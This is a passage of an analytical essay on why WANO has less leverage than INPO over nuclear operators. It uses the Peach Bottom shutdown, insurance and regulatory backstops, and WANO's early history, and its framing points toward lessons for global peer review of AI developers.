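# Why WANO has less leverage than INPO, and what this means for global AI peer review

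## INPO, WANO and what leverage means

Companies that run nuclear power plants inspect one another, a practice called peer review. Two industry bodies organise the reviews: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide. Each sends a team, largely of people from other operators, to spend two or three weeks at a plant. The team then writes a confidential report on the plant's strengths and the areas where it should improve. The two bodies run reviews in much the same way, but WANO has had less power to make a reluctant operator act on what a team finds.

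A common explanation is that INPO has a strong national regulator behind it, while WANO does not have one in every country where it works. If that is right, a global body for AI peer review would start from WANO's position. The companies that train the most capable AI models are in different countries, and there is no world government to back a body that sent reviewers to all of them.

### Two accidents and two organisations

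INPO came out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted in March 1979. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, concluded that meeting the regulations was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence", as quoted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO). The utilities formally established INPO in December 1979.

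INPO is a non-profit corporation whose board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives from its member companies. Every organisation with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously, and it now has 22 members. They pay dues according to how many sites and reactors they have, and the dues cover most of a budget of about $110 million. INPO gives these figures in a chapter it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). The Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order them shut. INPO has about 305 permanent staff, loaned employees bring the total to roughly 375, and the industry was due to supply some 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. The companies INPO reviews therefore govern it, fund it and help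 to staff it. This might lead INPO to go easy on them, so any influence it has over them needs explaining.

Operators from East and West founded WANO in May 1989, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. According to INPO's *Our history*, it now has more than 120 members running over 430 reactors. Membership is voluntary, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, says in *Operators* that every organisation operating a nuclear power plant has joined. The agency adds that WANO is not a regulator and has no direct association with governments.

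A member of WANO must affiliate with at least one regional centre, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris or Tokyo. According to WANO's *Who are our members*, it pays one fee to the London office for basic membership and another to its regional centre for services. A governing board sets policy, and the London office and the centres carry it out. The board has three members from each region, plus a chairperson, a president and a chief executive. A plant's location usually determines its centre, but the Chernobyl plant (ChNPP) belonged to the Moscow centre from 1989 and later moved to Paris.

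INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre and is also a WANO member, representing all the American operators. The centre's director, Steve Meng, is also an INPO vice president, according to WANO's *Atlanta Centre*, and INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, sits on WANO's governing board. Atlanta's members also include operators in Canada, Mexico, Argentina, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China. INPO therefore takes part in reviewing plants where the American regulator has no authority. These reviews are useful for separating the effect of the reviewers from the effect of the government behind them.

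### One review from preparation to follow-up

WANO began its peer reviews in 1991 and based them on INPO's experience. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes how a review ran at that time. WANO staff visited the plant in advance, and the plant prepared an information package for each reviewer. The team had a leader, an assistant leader and usually two reviewers for each area, such as operations, maintenance, engineering support or radiological protection. They spent the first week training and getting to know the plant.

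In the second week, reviewers mostly observe work around the plant, talk to the staff and compare what they see with WANO's written performance objectives and criteria. Every day they bring their observations to the whole team, and colleagues challenge each one by asking "so what?" A reviewer who has seen a worker skip a step in a procedure, for example, has to explain why it could matter for safety. The team also meets the plant's representatives daily to check its facts. In the third week, the reviewers sort the observations into a smaller number of findings and draft an interim report. Another person from WANO, the exit representative, joins them to make sure that they agree on what they will tell the host.

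The leader and the exit representative take another three to five weeks to finish the report. The leader then presents it at an exit meeting with the plant's manager and the company's chief executive. The chief executive's presence matters because many serious findings will need money or people that a plant manager does not control. In 2003 the same leader usually returned for a follow-up review a year to eighteen months later. WANO has since moved to a review every four years, with a follow-up after two years. It also tracks each plant's performance between reviews and, as Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported, gives the plant a confidential numerical rating after each review.

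In the United States, the two bodies' programmes have largely merged. INPO and WANO publish a joint set of performance objectives and criteria, and INPO's main plant evaluation is now conducted as a WANO peer review, with a smaller INPO visit at the two-year mark. The full review typically uses 18 to 25 experts, who among other things watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described for plant workers an INPO visit to the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators followed jobs across the site for two weeks and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement at the exit meeting. The final report was due about a month later.

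Few people read such a report. WANO presents its report to the member's senior management and shares the good practices, but not the criticism, with other members. INPO sends its report to the utility and a copy to the industry's mutual insurer, and it forbids members to pass the document outside their own organisations. The NRC gets no copy, but its resident inspectors may read the report at the plants where they are stationed. From August 1990 their instructions required them to read it, record that they had done so, compare it with the NRC's own inspection results and check that the utility had reported any significant safety issue. GAO found that the same instructions told them not to take the report away or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

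The case for secrecy is that people speak more freely. INPO officials told the auditors that publicity would put utilities on the defensive and lead them to aim for the legal minimum. Wahlström and colleagues made a similar point when comparing WANO's reviews with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wrote that because governments arrange the agency's reviews and the results often become public, the outcome in practice tends to be "a quite diplomatic report". But secrecy also means that journalists, investors and neighbours cannot press a company to fix a fault they have never heard of, so any pressure must come from the few people who know about it.

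### Finding a fault, persuading an operator, compelling an operator

A review might achieve three things that are easily confused. The review team may find a fault that the plant had missed or tolerated. It may persuade the company to fix the fault. Or somebody may compel the company to fix it.

Finding problems depends on the reviewers' skill and on the candour of the people they talk to. Peer review seems well suited to this because reviewers do the same jobs at home and know where to look. Persuading plants to fix the problems is harder. Wahlström and colleagues reported that the same observations tend to recur and offered several possible reasons: findings can be too abstract to act on, they can reflect dilemmas inside the organisation that have no good solution, or the plant can have too much else to do. WANO's staff recognised that observations recurred but had no clear view of how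 to deal with it. The host plant was responsible for fixing the problems, and WANO regarded the plant's manager as the customer for the review.

Neither INPO nor WANO can compel its members to act. GAO stated that INPO issues no regulations and has no legal authority over the utilities. INPO can, however, escalate a dispute, as it explains in its chapter of the NRC report. If a member will not resolve a significant safety issue, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive, then if necessary with the member's board of directors. As a last resort, INPO may suspend the company's membership. Each step makes the member more uncomfortable, but it is still persuasion. The NRC can compel a utility by fining it or taking a reactor out of service.

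Leverage is a review body's ability to get a member to make a costly change it would rather not make. It is stronger than polite advice but weaker than a legal order. A body can be excellent at finding faults and still have very little leverage, while one with no legal powers can have a lot if members have some other strong reason not to ignore it. One such reason is a backstop, an authority with legal power to punish operators or shut them down, whose possible action makes a voluntary body's findings risky to ignore. The backstop need not act often, or even know about the particular finding, as long as the operator believes it might step in.

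These terms make the common explanation testable. According to this explanation, INPO and WANO use similar methods, but a fault that INPO finds can lead, directly or indirectly, to action by a national regulator, while WANO's findings have no such force of their own. Plants outside the United States also have regulators, but these vary greatly in strength, and WANO has no general arrangement for reporting its findings to them. INPO does have such an arrangement. If it learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO accepts an obligation to make sure the NRC is told.

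Outside observers of INPO disagree about how much the regulator matters. Bill Reilly, co-chair of the commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, wanted "an INPO-like facility very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" for offshore drilling, according to an interview in Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), published the same day, credited INPO's success to harsh private reviews and the involvement of top executives, rather than to federal authority or penalties. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives the key. They must attend a meeting at which INPO discusses its plant evaluations, and none of them wants to be the one whose plant is rated badly.

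WANO may also have sometimes been worse than INPO at finding faults in the first place. Its teams work across languages. Wahlström and colleagues warned that interpreters make the work slow and cumbersome, and that reviewers can mistake an unfamiliar national practice for a bad one. If a team misses a fault or describes it too gently, a regulator that could step in will not help much.

### A simple model of when an operator fixes a fault

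A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that a review team has found a fault and the operator is deciding whether to fix it. The operator fixes it when

C < p × L + I + S

C is the cost of the repair minus the operator's direct gains from it, such as fewer breakdowns or a lower chance of an accident. The other side is the cost of leaving the fault alone. Here p is the chance that an authority acts, and L is the loss if it does, such as the revenue from months of enforced shutdown. I is the extra cost of insurance, and S is the loss of standing among peers, in money terms.

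An example with invented figures, in millions of dollars, shows how an operator might respond to the same review and the same finding with and without a strong backstop. The repair costs 40, a shutdown would cost 400, and embarrassment in front of other chief executives counts as a cost of 5. With a strong backstop, the probability of a shutdown, p, is 0.2 and the insurer charges 5 more. The expected cost of doing nothing is then 0.2 × 400 + 5 + 5 = 90, so the operator pays for the repair. Without a strong backstop, p is 0.02 and the insurer charges nothing extra. The expected cost of doing nothing is then only 0.02 × 400 + 0 + 5 = 13, so an operator that considers only cost doesn't repair the fault.

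On these figures, an operator will make any repair that costs less than 13 even when the review body has hardly any authority behind it. Such a body can therefore still do much good, and a high overall rate of completed recommendations is a poor measure of its leverage. The two arrangements differ only for repairs that cost between 13 and 90, such as a long outage, a major construction job or the removal of a management team. Neither is enough to get repairs that cost more than 90 done.

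The model doesn't make a regulator indispensable either. With p stuck at 0.02, the operator would still pay for the repair if standing among peers (S) were worth more than 32 instead of 5. That is roughly Morris's view of INPO, while Reilly emphasized p × L. The two terms may also depend on each other, which makes their effects hard to separate in practice. American chief executives have more reason to press a laggard if they expect the regulator to respond to one company's accident by tightening the rules for everyone. In that case, a weaker regulator would lower S as well as p.

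The American evidence on p does not fit the simplest version of the thesis well. INPO's standards deliberately go beyond the regulations, so a plant can fall far short of them without breaking any rule the NRC could enforce. And when GAO asked NRC staff in 1990 and 1991 for examples of using an INPO evaluation in their oversight, they could not name one. If INPO's force comes from the regulator, it must come mainly from what utilities fear will happen, because the NRC hardly ever acted on INPO's reports.

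## Peach Bottom and how INPO gets its force in the United States

Philadelphia Electric Company (PECo) seems not to have feared the NRC enough. It ran the Peach Bottom plant, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, and from the end of 1984 INPO repeatedly told its top executives that they were running the plant badly. They had still not fixed the problems when the NRC shut the plant in March 1987. The president and the chief executive both left in 1988, and the industry came to see the episode as a sign of INPO's power. That reputation looks less secure if we separate what INPO achieved before the NRC acted from what it achieved afterwards.

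Much of the evidence comes from a twelve-page letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to a committee of PECo's directors on 11 January 1988. PECo's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter and a thick set of earlier INPO documents. Pate was making a case against PECo's management, so his account of people's motives warrants some caution. But many of the attached letters and notes were written at the time of the events.

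### Two years of warnings

INPO found in its fourth evaluation of Peach Bottom, in December 1984, that performance was declining. At the exit meeting, the team told the chief executive, James Everett, and the president, John Austin, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to correct people who fell short. Plant managers believed that someone above them might overrule them if they enforced higher standards, a problem that only the company's top executives could fix.

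INPO came back earlier than usual, in December 1985. Before the next exit meeting, Pate wrote to Everett that standards at the station were "unacceptably low", and INPO then put Peach Bottom in category 5, the lowest. Its reviewers had listed 431 deficiencies, 141 of them in how people did their work. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since its previous visit to Peach Bottom and put only three others in category 5.

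PECo's managers had studied the findings in advance and came ready to challenge any that looked weak. They won the argument on four or five, and the discussion then focused on those. A week later, Pate wrote to Everett again. He accepted that some items were wrong or debatable, but pointed out that even if a fifth of the findings were dropped, Peach Bottom would have significantly more deficiencies than most plants. He wrote that PECo's staff were using their knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread the meeting, and that PECo's managers had disputed the findings to help INPO improve its inspections. He also promised not to rest until INPO's teams rated Peach Bottom among the best.

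PECo did draw up an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one after August 1986. It also put the manager of Limerick, its better plant, in charge of both plants, and at the end of 1986 it reorganised its nuclear management. INPO raised Peach Bottom's grade to 4 after an evaluation in October 1986. But PECo's changes weren't due to INPO alone. Austin attributed the first programme to the NRC's actions as well as INPO's criticism, and the second followed a meeting with the NRC's most senior staff official.

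INPO's own records suggest that it had achieved little at Peach Bottom. When it reviewed PECo's head office in October 1987, it found that the company had not carried out most of the recommendations from its many visits to the plant. INPO had also made recommendations based on accidents and near misses at other plants. That autumn it reopened 25 of these that Peach Bottom had marked as complete, because the plant's fixes had not solved the problems.

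The NRC had not done much better, which is awkward for the common explanation of INPO's strength. In June 1986 it sent PECo an assessment that criticised management's defensive attitude. The same month, NRC officials proposed a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by numerous operator errors. The agency's top staff official asked Everett to come to Washington, and in November the NRC's chairman met him privately. The NRC had full legal powers, had noticed much the same faults as INPO, and had complained about them at the highest level, but PECo still did not fix them. A regulator seems to need more than legal authority and a willingness to complain to be an effective backstop. The company also has to believe that the regulator might use its heaviest penalty, and $200,000 was a small sum for a company with two large reactors.

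INPO had also held back. At the January 1986 exit meeting, its team said that the record raised "substantial questions" about whether PECo was meeting its commitment to the industry. This hinted at the obligations of membership, but INPO did not suspend the company. Pate's chronology doesn't include any approach to the board of directors before the shutdown. He took his concerns to Everett and Austin each time. The case therefore shows that private warnings to a chief executive failed, but not what INPO might have achieved by going to the board in 1986.

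### The tip and the shutdown

In late 1986 PECo hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to help make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told PECo's management what they saw and, when that achieved nothing, reported it to the NRC.

The NRC's regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later the agency ordered PECo to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports the initial findings that, for at least five months, control-room staff, including supervisors, had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties, particularly on the night shift. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known.

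INPO evaluated the plant in October 1986, about five months before the order. It reported that weak supervision of operators had contributed to a large number of events at the plant, which was a good description of the underlying problem. But INPO also raised the plant's grade after the visit, and none of the warnings that Pate lists from before the shutdown mentions anyone being asleep. Operators can stay awake for two weeks while visitors are watching, but the General Electric engineers worked alongside them for months.

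The sequence of events suggests that the engineers' tip prompted the shutdown, though some later accounts credit INPO's concerns. NRC officials also cited a continuing pattern of ineffective management, but they were referring to the company's response to deficiencies that the NRC itself had identified. INPO may have made the NRC more willing to believe the tip, but it did not supply the tip and had no power to order the shutdown.

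### From the plant to the boardroom

INPO gained much better access once the reactors were shut down. In April 1987 Everett asked it to form a five-member industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. In August a committee of PECo's board asked Pate for a briefing. He told the directors that the company's recovery plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed.

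Pate was therefore asking for more than he expected the regulator to require. The NRC had long held that it should regulate plants and leave companies to manage their people. Its officials worried that a company would feel less responsible for safety if the government interfered in its management. INPO was an industry body led largely by chief executives, so it could criticise a chief executive more freely than the NRC could.

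NRC officials soon reached a similar view of the plan. On 11 September one of them telephoned a member of the industry panel to say that PECo was trying to blame everything on the operators, and the panel member told the company. Three days later PECo's executives met the NRC's commissioners in public and still gave the impression that the problems lay mainly at the plant, which the commissioners did not accept. According to Pate, Austin said afterwards that this was roughly the reaction he had expected and that it was one of the hurdles on the way to a restart.

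Even with both reactors idle, INPO struggled to get PECo to cooperate. It evaluated the plant again in September and put it back in category 5. At an exit meeting in October, Everett asked the reviewers, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December, PECo refused to let INPO see its internal investigation of the sleeping operators. Austin gave way only after a long telephone call in which Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. In the file, which was about seven inches thick, witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights among licensed operators.

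Pate's letter of January 1988 came close to calling for PECo's executives to be replaced. He wrote that PECo had removed operators, supervisors and the plant manager from their posts, while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable, and that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side would not be enough. He supplied a copy for every director and asked Everett to show the letter to the NRC's chairman and two of its senior officials, to the industry's mutual insurer, and to the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom. All of them had some power over PECo and would now know what INPO thought of its management.

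Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. Two weeks later PECo borrowed an executive, Corbin McNeill, from a New Jersey utility. He was to run PECo's nuclear operations until the NRC approved a restart, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that on 7 March PECo named a new president and announced that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April. Everett left the board in October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

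By the time an NRC commissioner visited in March 1989, the company had replaced managers from shift level to the chief executive, and about half of the new ones came from outside. The notes of that visit are filed with *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, a staff paper by Stello (1988). In April 1989, the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the shutdown order after two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

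The timing suggests that Pate's letter mattered. PECo's two top executives stayed in their posts for nine months after the shutdown, and within eight weeks of the letter one had resigned and the other had announced his retirement. But the directors had plenty of other reasons to act. Their reactors were earning nothing, the NRC had rejected the company's account of what had gone wrong, and the previous August the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission had taken up a case over the shutdown. The directors were also already looking for an outsider to lead the nuclear side.

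The shutdown probably made the directors willing to replace people, and INPO helped convince them whom to replace. PECo might have restarted Peach Bottom with much of the same leadership if INPO had not sent the letter. But the company had ignored so much of INPO's earlier advice that the directors probably would not have acted on it without the shutdown.

The case also shows a weakness in the simple model of when an operator fixes a fault, which treats the operator as a single decision-maker. Everett and the shareholders had different things to lose. New management would cost the shareholders little compared with two idle reactors, but Everett could lose his job if he admitted that the fault lay at head office. A change can therefore be worth making for the company but not for the person who receives the report. INPO took the decision to the directors, who had less to lose from the change.

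### Grades in front of other chief executives

INPO rarely needs to send a letter like that one. Most of its influence comes from an annual routine. INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference each year, usually in November, its president takes the chief executives into a private room without their staff and tells them every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain on the spot what went wrong and what the company is doing about it. At the dinner afterwards, in front of the other guests, INPO congratulates by name only the plants with a 1.

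Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had an INPO rating of 1 and most of the rest had a 2. Only 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or a 4, so a company with a 4 stood out. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. By then the industry understood a 5 to mean that a plant should shut down, although Peach Bottom had kept running for more than a year after its first 5.

The routine works partly through embarrassment. A chief executive can tell his own board that a confidential report is too harsh, but he will find it harder to persuade a room of people who run the same kind of plant and have had the same reviewers. The other companies also learn from the grades where help is needed, and they can lend experienced managers to a struggling member. PECo's borrowing of McNeill is an extreme example.

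The other chief executives protect their own companies when they press a laggard. After Three Mile Island, American utilities knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could damage all of them, however well they ran their own. The political scientist Joseph Rees calls them *Hostages of Each Other* in the title of his book, which treats the industry as a community that regulates itself and devotes a chapter to what he calls communal pressure.

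Chief executives partly fear how the public would react to an accident at another company's plant. After a Japanese company's plant at Fukushima had an accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its own nuclear plants. The executives also fear that the NRC would tighten the rules for everyone or keep reactors of the same design shut, so the pressure they put on one another is only partly independent of the regulator.

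PECo's case shows that a grade can do little by itself. Everett knew in January 1986 that INPO had put Peach Bottom in the lowest category, along with very few other plants. He promised to do better, but 20 months later the plant was in the same category. Grades can also be wrong. INPO gave Peach Bottom a 4 in late 1986, which would have led other companies to think the plant was improving when its operators were sleeping on shift.

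### Insurance and shared liability

American nuclear operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company they own. It covers damage to a plant, decontamination costs and losses while the plant can't generate power. NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with the best INPO grades and expects the companies it insures to belong to INPO. No company has tried to leave INPO, but one that left would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would probably discuss ending its cover.

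NEIL therefore gives INPO force in two ways. First, a poor grade costs a company money every year, even if nothing goes wrong and the NRC never hears of it. Second, a company can't easily escape INPO by resigning, because it would put its insurance at risk. The same risk strengthens INPO's final sanction, suspension, which would otherwise mean little to a company that wanted to leave.

A mutual insurer could do this without any regulator, since it is only protecting its owners' money, but federal rules give it more leverage. The NRC requires reactor owners to take reasonable steps to obtain at least $1.06 billion of property insurance, so that they can stabilise and clean up a plant after an accident. A company that lost its cover with NEIL would therefore have a problem with the NRC as well.

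The insurance link already existed when PECo was ignoring INPO. In November 1984, at NEIL's request and as a condition of insurance, PECo told INPO to send NEIL a copy of every evaluation report on PECo's reactors, so NEIL was entitled to see the bad reports of 1984 and 1985 long before the NRC shut the plant. Whatever pressure NEIL applied was too weak to change how PECo ran Peach Bottom. Premiums are probably a better way to get a company to make ordinary repairs than to get it to remove its leaders.

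The Price-Anderson Act adds a second shared cost by spreading liability for harm to the public across the industry. The owner of each plant site carries about $500 million of liability insurance. If claims from an accident exceed that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe up to about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

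The Act gives companies a reason to support INPO and to want it to be strict with other companies, but it does little to make a particular company obey a particular finding. No American accident has been costly enough to trigger the shared payments. If the chance of such an accident were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost would be at most $158,000 a year per reactor, which is very little for a nuclear plant. The liability was also much smaller during the dispute over Peach Bottom, since each reactor's share was only $5 million until Congress raised the limit in 1988.

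### The NRC's power over the licence

The NRC can stop a plant from running if it loses confidence in the people who run it. That was its legal ground at Peach Bottom, where it did not have to wait for an accident or prove that one was likely. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would operate the plant safely.

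The NRC's fines were trivial compared with a two-year shutdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* reports that the NRC later proposed to fine PECo $1.25 million and 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. At an illustrative price of $30 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $720,000 a day, so the corporate fine was worth less than two days of output from one reactor.

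A regulator with this much power can influence a company without exercising it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, gave an example in *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), an NRC panel discussion with industry leaders. When he worked for a utility, he came across maintenance jobs that his colleagues had labelled as regulatory and that would cost nearly a million dollars. He asked which rule the plant had broken. The plant had broken none; it had scheduled the work because inspectors had asked some questions.

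Nieh told the story as an example of waste, and the money might have done more for safety elsewhere. But the story also shows that a utility will spend a large sum because a regulator seems interested. INPO benefits from the same caution. If its reviewers find that a plant's operators are careless, the managers have to consider that an NRC inspector may notice the same thing next month, or that the carelessness will cause an incident the NRC must investigate. This gives them a reason to fix the problem while it is still private, even if INPO doesn't report them.

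The NRC has also lent INPO some authority more directly. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that the agency had in effect delegated part of its regulatory role to INPO by relying on it to oversee training programmes for operations and maintenance staff. According to Wellock's *Near Death*, NRC managers also kept a watch list of troubled plants before the agency adopted its present inspection system.

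INPO and the NRC now share more information with each other than they used to. INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, said in the same NRC discussion that INPO had not been very transparent with the regulator 13 years earlier but was now much more so. Michael King, the NRC's top staff official, added that INPO had sometimes noticed a decline before the NRC did, at plants that were meeting every legal requirement. Closer contact should make INPO's findings harder to ignore, but it might also make plant staff less candid with reviewers if they think the NRC will hear what they say.

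Without the NRC, INPO would still have some leverage. Chief executives could still compare grades, a mutual insurer could still charge bad plants more, and the Price-Anderson Act would still make operators share the cost of an accident. But in 1986 PECo had a bottom grade, an insurer with access to INPO's reports and at least some shared liability, and these pressures did not make it change. Its leaders left only after the NRC had used its power over the licence.

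Peach Bottom is only one case, and it may understate how well the other pressures work. It is well documented because INPO's usual methods failed there. When a poor grade is enough to make a chief executive replace a plant manager or pay for a long outage, the report stays confidential and the public doesn't hear about it. The same grade may also have carried more weight after 1988 than in 1986, because a chief executive who received one knew that a peer at PECo had dismissed INPO's warnings and lost his position.

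### The start-ups outside INPO

A change in American nuclear policy now provides some further evidence. The NRC has been under unusual political pressure since the beginning of 2025. President Trump's administration removed one of its commissioners that year, and the agency lost its top staff official, its general counsel and many other employees. The White House now reviews the NRC's rules before they become final. In February 2026 a group of former commissioners and senior staff met to discuss these events, and *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises what they said. Several feared that commissioners and staff would become less willing to resist the White House.

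Nieh disagrees that the agency has lost its independence. He told the industry panel that working with the rest of the government towards national energy goals gives the NRC a purpose without putting it under undue pressure. He also plans to reduce inspections at existing plants. He argues that the plants perform very well and that the industry, including INPO, already checks them closely. In an interview with Camacho, he called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

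The argument for fewer NRC inspections may be circular, because it relies on INPO being effective, and INPO may be effective partly because the NRC inspects. Willard seems aware of this. He told the same audience that the NRC was moving in exactly the right direction, but also that INPO believes in a strong, independent regulator and benefits from having one.

All existing operators still belong to INPO. The doubts are about new companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, that want to build smaller or unconventional reactors. In April 2026, Camacho asked the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors about INPO. Only one, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme but made no commitment. Two others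 replied without answering the question, and two did not reply.

Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said that the company could not yet commit itself fully to INPO's approach because it did not know enough about how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Until it knew more, it would use good practices from INPO and elsewhere. This roughly fits the backstop explanation, since the company wants to know what the regulator will demand before it decides how far to submit to a voluntary body. One participant in the meeting that Bowen and Ponangi described said that some of the start-ups disdained INPO and were turning to a government research laboratory for advice.

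But Glotfelty also had a more ordinary reason. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors run by utilities with big staffs, and he said adapting them to smaller reactors needed careful thought. A microreactor might have only a handful of people on site, so some of INPO's standards for supervisors and shift crews may make little sense there. INPO accepts that there is a difference, and has set up an advisory committee on new plants and invited the newcomers to help shape the support it offers them.

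Most of these companies have also never built a reactor, and many have designs only on paper, so INPO's reviewers would have little to observe. The companies haven't had the chance to see the commercial benefits either. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An established operator can compare its INPO dues with the savings from avoiding such shutdowns. Morris suggested that INPO may look like more red tape to a start-up with no revenue.

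The figure of one in nine also needs care because it counts companies in INPO's supplier programme, which is separate from the membership that every operating utility holds. The programme had 11 reactor developers in all. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more and was in early talks with another five. Place said these together made up most of the leading companies in the new market.

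A participant in the February meeting described some of the developers in INPO's programme, such as TerraPower and X-energy, as content with the NRC's licensing process. Several companies in the pilot programme are going through the Energy Department instead. Companies that expect to deal with the NRC soon may therefore be keener to work with INPO. But they also tend to be older, better funded and closer to building something, and any of these could explain the difference.

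Better evidence will come when the start-ups have reactors to run. They will then need insurance, and insurers already use INPO's standards in deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. If the start-ups join INPO then, even though the NRC has cut back, it will suggest that insurance can supply much of the pressure that people credit to the regulator. If they find cover elsewhere and stay out, the backstop explanation will look stronger. It will be harder to tell whether the established utilities become slower to make expensive changes as the NRC inspects them less. INPO's reports are confidential, and membership is a poor guide, since PECo belonged to INPO throughout the years when it ignored most of INPO's advice.

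## WANO from 1989 to 2010: a voluntary association with no enforcer

Almost every nuclear operator in the world belonged to WANO from the start, but for the first twenty years membership required very little of them. An operator could go a decade or more between reviews and could leave its mishaps out of WANO's shared database. Even so, the worst-performing reactors improved greatly over those years, which suggests that a review body can achieve something without an enforcer.

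### An association that both sides of the Cold War could join

A little over a year after the Chernobyl accident, executives from 29 countries met in Paris, and nearly all of them agreed that they needed an international safety organisation. Zack Pate, who as INPO's president wrote the letter to PECo's directors, played a large part in setting up WANO. He was its chairman from 1997 to 2002, and shortly before he stepped down he described its history and results to the NRC's commissioners, who then questioned him at length. The transcript is the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002).

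In May 1989, nearly all of the 150 authorities that ran nuclear plants gathered in Moscow to sign WANO's charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. WANO's first task was to get Soviet and Western operators talking to each other. It arranged exchange visits, and within two years staff from every Soviet plant had visited plants in the West and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough*, a report on WANO's 2003 general meeting, describes communication between East and West as WANO's main aim until 1996.

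Many of the founding members were also state-owned. The Soviet government ran its own plants. WANO's first chairman, Walter Marshall, headed Britain's state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board, and its second, Rémy Carle, came from France's state-owned Électricité de France (EDF). A foreign body with power over these plants would have been giving orders to governments, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet Union agreeing to that in 1989.

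State ownership can also weaken a national regulator's threat to shut a plant, because the government owns the plant and needs its electricity. Armenia is an extreme case. Its only nuclear plant closed for years after an earthquake, and only one of its two reactors restarted. Pate found that the country had brownouts whenever that reactor stopped. He had worried that the staff would feel pressure to keep it running even when it was unsafe, but he came to think that the country's dependence on them had made them more careful. He may have been right about the staff, but an Armenian regulator could hardly have made a convincing threat to close the plant.

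Public ownership does not always have this effect. The Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to the US government, and it shut five reactors in 1985 over concerns about management and operations. One was still idle 18 years later (WANO 2003). But the NRC regulated the Authority, and many of WANO's other state-owned members had no comparable regulator.

### Four centres and a small office in London

WANO's founders gave most of the work to the four regional centres, each with its own governing board. Pate told the commissioners that the London office was "literally" a coordinating centre. As chairman, Pate ran WANO from Atlanta, and his successor, Hajimu Maeda of Kansai Electric, was going to run it from Japan.

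Pate thought the regional design had been invaluable in overcoming language and cultural barriers. He described a review of the Loviisa plant in Finland, which has Russian-designed reactors. Nine of the sixteen or so reviewers came from the Moscow centre's members, and the rest came from western Europe, Atlanta and Tokyo and knew other ways of running a plant. The team worked in Russian. But he conceded that regions sometimes chose reviewers only from their own members, and said the London office needed to encourage more mixing.

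The regional structure also limited the help a struggling member could get. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield pointed out that INPO and its members had people at the Cooper plant in Nebraska at the time, helping it recover, and asked whether WANO did anything similar. Pate said that this would be up to the region, which would have to find people with the same language and culture, and that in practice WANO did little of it.

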